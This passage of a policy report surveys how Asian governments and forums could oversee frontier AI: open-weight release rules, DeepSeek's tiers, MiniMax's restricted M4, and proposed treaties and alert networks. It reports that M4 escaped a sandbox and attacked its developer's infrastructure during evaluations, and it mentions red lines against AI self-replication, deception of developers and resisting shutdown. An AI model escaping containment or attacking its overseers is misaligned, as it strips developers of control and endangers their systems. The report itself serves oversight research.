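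Duties on the local companies and hospitals that build services on the weights, including Vietnam's classification rule, also still apply. They protect patients from a hospital's carelessness but do not affect someone who downloads the model to attack a hospital.

Testing before release can still reduce the danger from such attackers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes opening a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively reduced. To be useful, the tests should include attempts to remove the safeguards through retraining.

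In a staged release, a developer first offers the model through its own service and publishes the weights later. The delay lets the developer observe real misuse and gives software companies time to fix weaknesses that the model can find. For this to work, the developer must be willing to cancel the final stage if the earlier ones go badly. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that anyone could download the model by October.

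### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that DeepSeek must test every model whose weights it plans to publish in all four areas, without the guardrails of its online service.

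The tests measure a model's abilities, its tendency to use them, and how well the safeguards work. DeepSeek then assigns the model a tier in each risk area by comparing it with other companies' models.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety evaluations |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Further analysis against risk limits, strict safeguards and approval by the ethics committee |
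| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the limit |

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). This policy improves on China's filing tests, which set no pass mark for hacking or biological weapons.

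Because the tiers are relative, however, a model can move down a tier without becoming safer. Suppose the best open-weight model solves 50 percent of a set of hacking challenges, the best closed model solves 80 percent, and DeepSeek's new model solves 60 percent. DeepSeek's model belongs in L2. If a competitor then releases an open-weight model that solves 65 percent, DeepSeek's model falls into L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval.

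The reasoning is that attackers could download the competitor's model anyway, so releasing a slightly weaker one adds little danger. That is sensible for a single release. But if several developers follow the same rule, each can publish a model slightly stronger than the last, and together they can reach a level that none of them would have approved in one step. Strict limits that do not change with the competition can prevent this. DeepSeek's policy refers to red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and these categories could help provide such limits.

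DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek describes the policy as an internal framework, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), and records the L3 safety margin internally. Outsiders can therefore repeat the tests and dispute the tier only after DeepSeek has released the weights. They cannot use the published summary to check whether the committee ignored a bad result. 刘 notes that it is not yet clear whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

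### MiniMax's restricted release

MiniMax restricted some abilities in the public version of its M4 model, which it announced in December 2026, and will offer them separately to a small number of approved research institutions in China (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). M4 has 2.7 trillion parameters, enough to meet the size test in China's draft catalogue.

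MiniMax is cautious because of what M4 did during the company's own evaluations and training. M4 broke modern cryptographic schemes that had passed peer review and had no publicly known breaks. It found and patched many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used kinds of open-source software. It also combined vulnerabilities to escape a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure, which led the company to strengthen its defences.

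Ma's report in the state newspaper Global Times gives no score that triggers a restriction and does not identify who at MiniMax decides or how the company restricted M4. The method matters a lot if anyone can download the public version, because users can often undo a learned refusal easily but may struggle to restore a removed ability.

Outsiders can test the public version for abilities that MiniMax meant to remove, but foreign safety institutes cannot examine the full version because only domestic institutions are eligible. So although officials in Seoul or Singapore know that M4 can break some cryptography, they have no direct way to find out how much of that ability remains in the version their companies use.

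### Independent testing against wider misuse

Open weights help countries that have no frontier developer to test models independently. The safety institutes' joint exercises relied heavily on open-weight models, and researchers in Jakarta could repeat those tests in Indonesian without permission. They could also inspect the model's internal workings and keep using it if Washington or Beijing imposed new controls. The Jamestown Foundation notes that Singapore based its national language model on Qwen, so its officials have a practical reason to understand how Qwen behaves.

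An institute still needs skilled staff and enough chips to test an open-weight model, which favours Japan, South Korea and Singapore over poorer countries. The results apply to that model and reveal little about a closed one such as Mythos. If the tests begin only after the model is published, officials can warn hospitals or restrict local services, but they cannot prevent the release.

There is also good evidence that open weights spread dangerous capabilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models in capability, but that open models lagged far behind in safety. A closed developer's restrictions may therefore delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by only a few months, until a comparable open model appears.

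Once weights are released, authorities can still regulate hosts and deployers and prosecute attackers. Defenders can also use the same weights, as when M4 patched the flaws it found. But this helps much more against hacking than against biological threats, because a software company can send out a repair in days, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. The case for withholding weights is therefore strongest for models that could help somebody make a pathogen.

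A developer could allow independent testing without publishing a model by giving several Asian institutes the weights, or access without filters, for a few weeks before release. This would add little protection if the model were well below the best open ones, because attackers already have something better. For a model at DeepSeek's L3 level, it would provide most of the benefit of independent testing while the developer could still cancel the release.

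The main difficulty is that Asian governments cannot count on such access. A developer can refuse it, as MiniMax has in effect done with M4's restricted abilities, or the developer's government can forbid the transfer, as the US government did in June. This uncertainty is the best argument for continuing to publish capable models. The United States and China could weaken that argument by exempting recognised foreign safety institutes from their export controls.

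## Which international forums could join these regimes?

Asian governments discuss AI in at least seven international forums, but none of them can order a developer to test a frontier model or report a failure. Governments have mostly produced general declarations in the forums that include both the United States and China, although companies made more specific safety promises at the Seoul summit in 2024. The Hiroshima Process, which the G7 group of wealthy democracies started without China, does more detailed work on what developers should disclose. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July 2026, is based on a treaty but is still preparing to open.

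| Forum | Members | Subject | Legal force | Concrete output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Process | G7, plus a Friends Group of 66 countries and regions | Conduct of advanced AI developers | Voluntary | Code of conduct; public company reports |
| AI summits | Vary by summit | Safety at first, later also access and growth | Voluntary | Company safety commitments; declarations |
| ASEAN | 11 Southeast Asian countries | AI governance in general | Voluntary | Two guides; agreement on a safety network |
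| APEC | 21 Pacific economies | Trade, growth and skills | Voluntary | AI initiative for 2026–2030 |
| UN panel and dialogue | All UN members | AI outside the military | No binding decisions | A panel of 40 experts |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | Cooperation, access and safety | Treaty that sets up the organisation | Founding agreement only |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Economic policy | Voluntary | AI principles of 2019 |

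### Who sits where

The next table shows membership for the main Asian governments. The Friends Group column uses a May 2025 list from *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting*, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and the group has grown since. Indonesia must have joined later, because it sent a minister to the March 2026 meeting and Brazil was the only observer there. Published accounts name only some of the countries that signed the WAICO agreement, so a government marked "not named" may still have signed.

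| Government | Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Hiroshima Friends Group | APEC | G20 | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | No | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| India | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not named |
| Taiwan | No | Not listed | Yes | No | Not named |
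| Vietnam | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysia | No | Yes | Yes | No | Not named |
| Thailand | No | Yes | Yes | No | Not named |
| Philippines | Yes | Not listed | Yes | No | Not named |

Indonesia, Vietnam, Laos and Brunei belong to both the Japanese-led group and the Chinese-led organisation, so Southeast Asia is not split between the two. These countries could introduce one group's test method or reporting form to the other, although they have few testers of frontier models themselves. Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, has a seat only in APEC.

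### The Hiroshima Process

The G7 governments began the Hiroshima Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, and that October agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under the code, developers should test models before and after release, let outsiders test them, protect the weights and share information about incidents. It lists weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and self-replication among the risks to examine, which makes it more specific about frontier dangers than most Asian law.

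The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a questionnaire in which companies can report how they follow the code. Nineteen organisations filed the first reports, published in 2025. The OECD began piloting a revised questionnaire in March, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The new version is shorter so that smaller companies can take part.

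A shorter form will probably bring in more companies, but it does little to help regulators compare models. Developers describe their own practices and need not use the same tests, and the OECD publishes their answers without auditing them. If two developers each report that they test whether their models can help with hacking, officials in Seoul still cannot tell whether one model solved 10 percent of the challenges and the other 60 percent.

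The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) adopted an action plan for the year at its March meeting in Tokyo, which 190 people attended. Every item is voluntary, and most are seminars, training courses and websites. Two come closer to frontier oversight:

- Japan and Singapore will map the Hiroshima code to ASEAN's expanded guide on generative AI. A Southeast Asian ministry could then see which parts of a developer's Hiroshima report answer its own questions.
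- SaferAI, a European non-profit, planned a workshop on how to model large-scale risks to society from frontier AI.

The plan also shows how loosely the group works. The Japanese and Singaporean regulators lead its interoperability study with a South Korean preparatory school, which will compare the reporting framework with rules for schools.

Anthropic already uses the Hiroshima framework to report on its policy for managing the risks of more capable models. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the associated group of companies and organisations, but the group's June 2025 membership list includes no Chinese developer. A regulator in Jakarta who relied on Hiroshima reports would therefore learn little about the Chinese open-weight models that local companies use.

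### From Seoul to Delhi

Asian governments hosted or co-hosted three of the first four AI summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley in November 2023. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, France and India co-hosted the third in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in Delhi in February 2026, according to *Economic Diplomacy* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

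The Seoul summit produced the most for frontier safety. Sixteen companies, including Samsung, the Korean internet company Naver and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to define in advance the threshold at which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. In a separate statement, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, but China did not sign.

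The companies set their own thresholds, and no authority can punish a company for ignoring them. Still, the commitments gave Chinese and Western developers a common format for safety policies. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed similar commitments under a Chinese industry alliance. DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026 follows the same general approach.

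More countries joined the later summits, but the declarations became less detailed. China and India signed the Paris declaration, while the United States and Britain refused. The United States and China both endorsed the Delhi declaration, which called for secure and trustworthy AI but did not require testing or set any thresholds. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in 2027. The summits have no permanent secretariat, so the host largely decides how much attention frontier safety gets.

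### ASEAN and APEC

ASEAN's leaders agreed in October 2025 to set up an AI Safety Network, proposed by Malaysia, to help members share research, expertise and good practice. Singapore chairs ASEAN's working group on AI governance, the body behind the mapping project with Japan. ASEAN decides by consensus and rarely binds its members, so the network's value will depend on its staff and money. A shared team of testers could help countries such as Laos and Cambodia, which could not afford national institutes of their own.

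APEC has 21 member economies around the Pacific, including the United States but not India. Because it admits "economies" rather than states, China and Taiwan can both take part. In November 2025 APEC's leaders adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030 that focuses on innovation, skills and infrastructure. China hosted APEC in 2026 and scheduled the leaders' meeting for 19 November in Shenzhen.

APEC's privacy certificate for companies that move personal data across borders is a useful precedent for recognition. Approved bodies check each company. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan, the Philippines and the United States all joined the scheme. In 2022 the participants moved it into a new forum outside APEC so that other countries could take part. A certificate for AI testers could also start with a few willing economies, without all 21 APEC members agreeing on the substance.

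### The UN panel and WAICO

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits without prescribing policy. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over US objection. The August 2025 resolution scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

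The panel could give Asian governments a shared account of what frontier models can do, which would help those that have no testers. It cannot demand a developer's results or inspect a model. An annual report also goes out of date quickly because developers release stronger models every few months.

China first proposed WAICO in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's APEC summit. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, 12 Asian countries and 10 African countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Brunei and Iran, signed at the end of the month (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

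In early November, China's legislature became the first to approve the agreement. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that there are 38 founding members and that preparations for full operations continue. Beijing's announced priorities are practical cooperation and helping developing countries build their AI abilities.

WAICO's aims also include safety. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, calling WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023. But a treaty can create an organisation without obliging any developer to do anything. WAICO would become relevant to frontier oversight if it tested models for members that cannot test them themselves, or collected incident reports from Chinese developers.

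Most of India's BRICS partners joined WAICO, but India did not. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion piece in The Week, suggests security concerns and India's other alignments as possible reasons, and warns that India may lose influence over later rules. Without India and the United States, WAICO cannot serve as the region's only forum for safety tests.

### US–China talks

The United States and China, which build most frontier models, also have their own channel. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open government talks on AI safety. China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States had issued no parallel statement when Asia Society analysed the plans some weeks later. The two sides still had to settle the agenda and the delegations. On the American side, the talks grew out of trade negotiations led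 by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department does not usually handle AI.

Asia Society expects the talks to begin with misuse that both governments already recognise as dangerous, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. In the most optimistic case, they would also cover loss of control and AI that improves itself. Cyberattacks are an awkward place to start, as Asia Society acknowledges, because Washington accuses Chinese hackers of targeting American infrastructure. Biological and nuclear misuse may be easier to discuss, since neither government wants a third party to acquire such weapons.

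Asia Society sees mistrust as only part of the difficulty, because in both countries the bodies that can test models are not the ones with authority.

In the United States, the main testing body is CAISI, which has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI but cannot block a release. Its political position is also weak. The White House removed CAISI's new head after four days in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. Security agencies have more power, but they specialise in networks and foreign threats rather than in how models behave.

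The US government tried to join the two with an executive order in June 2026. The order sets up a classified test of models' hacking ability and encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Developers can refuse, and the test leaves out most other dangers. The nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have more experience with secret tests. Since April 2024, they have checked whether Anthropic's models could help with nuclear and radiological weapons.

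The two sides would also struggle to choose matching delegations. CAISI is a government agency, while its nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network that does no testing itself. Another of China's leading AI institutes is on a US trade blacklist. When Chinese researchers say they need access to a model to assess it, American officials may suspect them of trying to obtain the technology.

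Earlier talks partly support this argument. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel ended after the change of US president. Asia Society blames this mainly on delegations of generalists without technical capacity, but a new president might have dropped a well-staffed channel too. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They needed no testing agency for this, because the promise concerned their own conduct. Weak testing bodies are a much greater obstacle to an agreement that depends on what a model can do, such as a shared limit on hacking ability.

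Other Asian governments are not part of these talks, though their hospitals and banks rely on American and Chinese models. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one or two years and to lead to technical channels and limited confidence-building measures rather than a single treaty.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to use the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to reach a broader agreement on AI. In September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global deal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November, he warned that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, 2026, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

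The proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026)). Leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Britain has no dedicated AI law and intends to seek international agreement before it writes one (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). This may reassure governments that dislike regulation, but Britain is also asking others to accept safeguards it has not yet put into its own law.

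China, India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea are the G20 members from East, Southeast and South Asia. Burnham set out the plan a year before the summit, and what the five would sign is still open. Their current rules suggest which parts would be easy:

- **Human intervention** fits most of them. South Korea requires a person in charge of high-impact AI, India's voluntary guidelines recommend human approval for critical actions, and Xi has called for measures against loss of control.
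- **Incident reporting** would require new rules in most of the five. India and China have short deadlines for cyber incidents, but these do not cover a model that resists shutdown in a test.
- **Independent safety checks** would change the most. None of the five requires an outside body to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release.

G20 leaders decide by consensus, so a single member can weaken the text, and their declarations are not legally binding. At Osaka in 2019, under Japan's presidency, the leaders, including those of the United States and China, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. Those principles call for safe and accountable AI but do not specify any test. A compact that general would not change South Korea's compute threshold or China's filing tests.

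### A treaty on prohibited capabilities

A more ambitious approach is a treaty that bans models with certain abilities. The most persuasive advocates are the scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, because they come from both China and the West. Asia Society notes that the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, signed the group's statements on red lines alongside Western colleagues. The group's Beijing statement of March 2024 listed five red lines for AI systems: copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks autonomously, and deceiving their developers.

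The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a separate public appeal from September 2025, asked governments to reach such an agreement by the end of 2026, but they have not done so.

The main objection is that compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can only infer a model's abilities from tests, and a score may double when the testers allow more attempts. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the danger of a ban without inspection, because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years.

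Some models may also have crossed such a line already, including MiniMax's M4, which attacked the company's own infrastructure. If a treaty banned models with that ability, developers would have a strong reason not to test for it. A narrower treaty could instead ban an act, such as publishing the weights of a model that outside testers have not checked for its ability to help with pathogens. Anyone can see when a developer publishes weights, so violations would be much easier to detect.

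Asian law offers little that either version of the treaty could use. South Korea's compute threshold could help identify which developers a treaty should cover. China's draft export catalogue would ban the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code. This comes close to prohibiting a capability, but the ban would not stop developers from building and using the technology inside China.

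### A small group with shared tests and alerts

A few governments could agree to test models together and warn one another about serious incidents, without waiting for a global treaty. Singapore has done the most to build such cooperation, since it led or co-led all three joint exercises of the safety-institute network. Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain already belong to the network and would be natural partners.

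Alerts would let governments warn each other about real incidents, which the joint exercises do not do. Suppose a developer tells the science ministry in Seoul that its agent has broken into a customer's computers. The ministry could send the model's version, the type of weakness and the signs of intrusion to Tokyo and Singapore the same day, leaving out customer names and working attack code. Hospitals there could then start watching for those signs before an attack reached them.

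Existing reporting deadlines would be more useful if governments shared the reports they received. India's six-hour deadline for reporting cyberattacks is much shorter than the 24 hours in South Korea's guidance or Vietnam's 72 hours. If an event triggered all three duties at about the same time, India could pass on the report it received and warn South Korea and Vietnam well before their own deadlines.

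The governments could build the channel on an existing network, the Asia Pacific Computer Emergency Response Team. It began in 2003, links national cyber teams from China, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore and Taiwan, and holds a joint drill every year. Its members know how to exchange technical warnings despite political disputes. They would need a new format for AI incidents, with fields for the model, its tools and its safeguards.

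The strongest objection is that a group can share only what its members learn. Among the likely Asian members, only South Korea legally requires developers to submit safety results, and that duty may not cover an internal test. An American developer can decline to inform the Japanese government, and the US government can restrict access, as it did in June 2026. Australia plans to make incident reports a condition of selling in its market. If every member required the same report, the group would learn more, because developers would find it harder to abandon five markets than one.

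### Standards and company practice

Japan is the leading advocate of gradual alignment, mainly through the Hiroshima Process. Countries could keep their national laws at the start, while companies adopt similar practices. Standards bodies would then turn the best practices into agreed methods, and governments would later refer to those methods in their own rules.

Trade law gives international standards some force, because members of the World Trade Organization must generally base their technical rules for goods on them where suitable ones exist. If ISO and IEC published a standard test for hacking ability, a government that required a very different test for AI-equipped machines might have to justify the difference. The effect on online chatbots is less certain, because different trade rules apply to services.

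The main objection is that companies influence both the practice and the standard. They may agree on whatever is cheap to do, and a regulator who adopts the result gives it official approval. Companies could also agree on a poor method, such as DeepSeek's release tiers, which shift with the competition. Standards bodies tend to take years to produce a document, while new kinds of agents appear every few months.

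Asian rules already offer several ways to make a good standard binding. South Korea's science ministry could cite it in the notice on high-performance AI. TC260 could add it to the tests used in China's filing system, Singapore could include it in the baseline tests it plans to require, and Japanese officials could write it into procurement contracts. Vietnam could refer to it in the requirements for certifying high-risk systems. Each government could set its own schedule and pass mark, and a developer could run the same test for all five.
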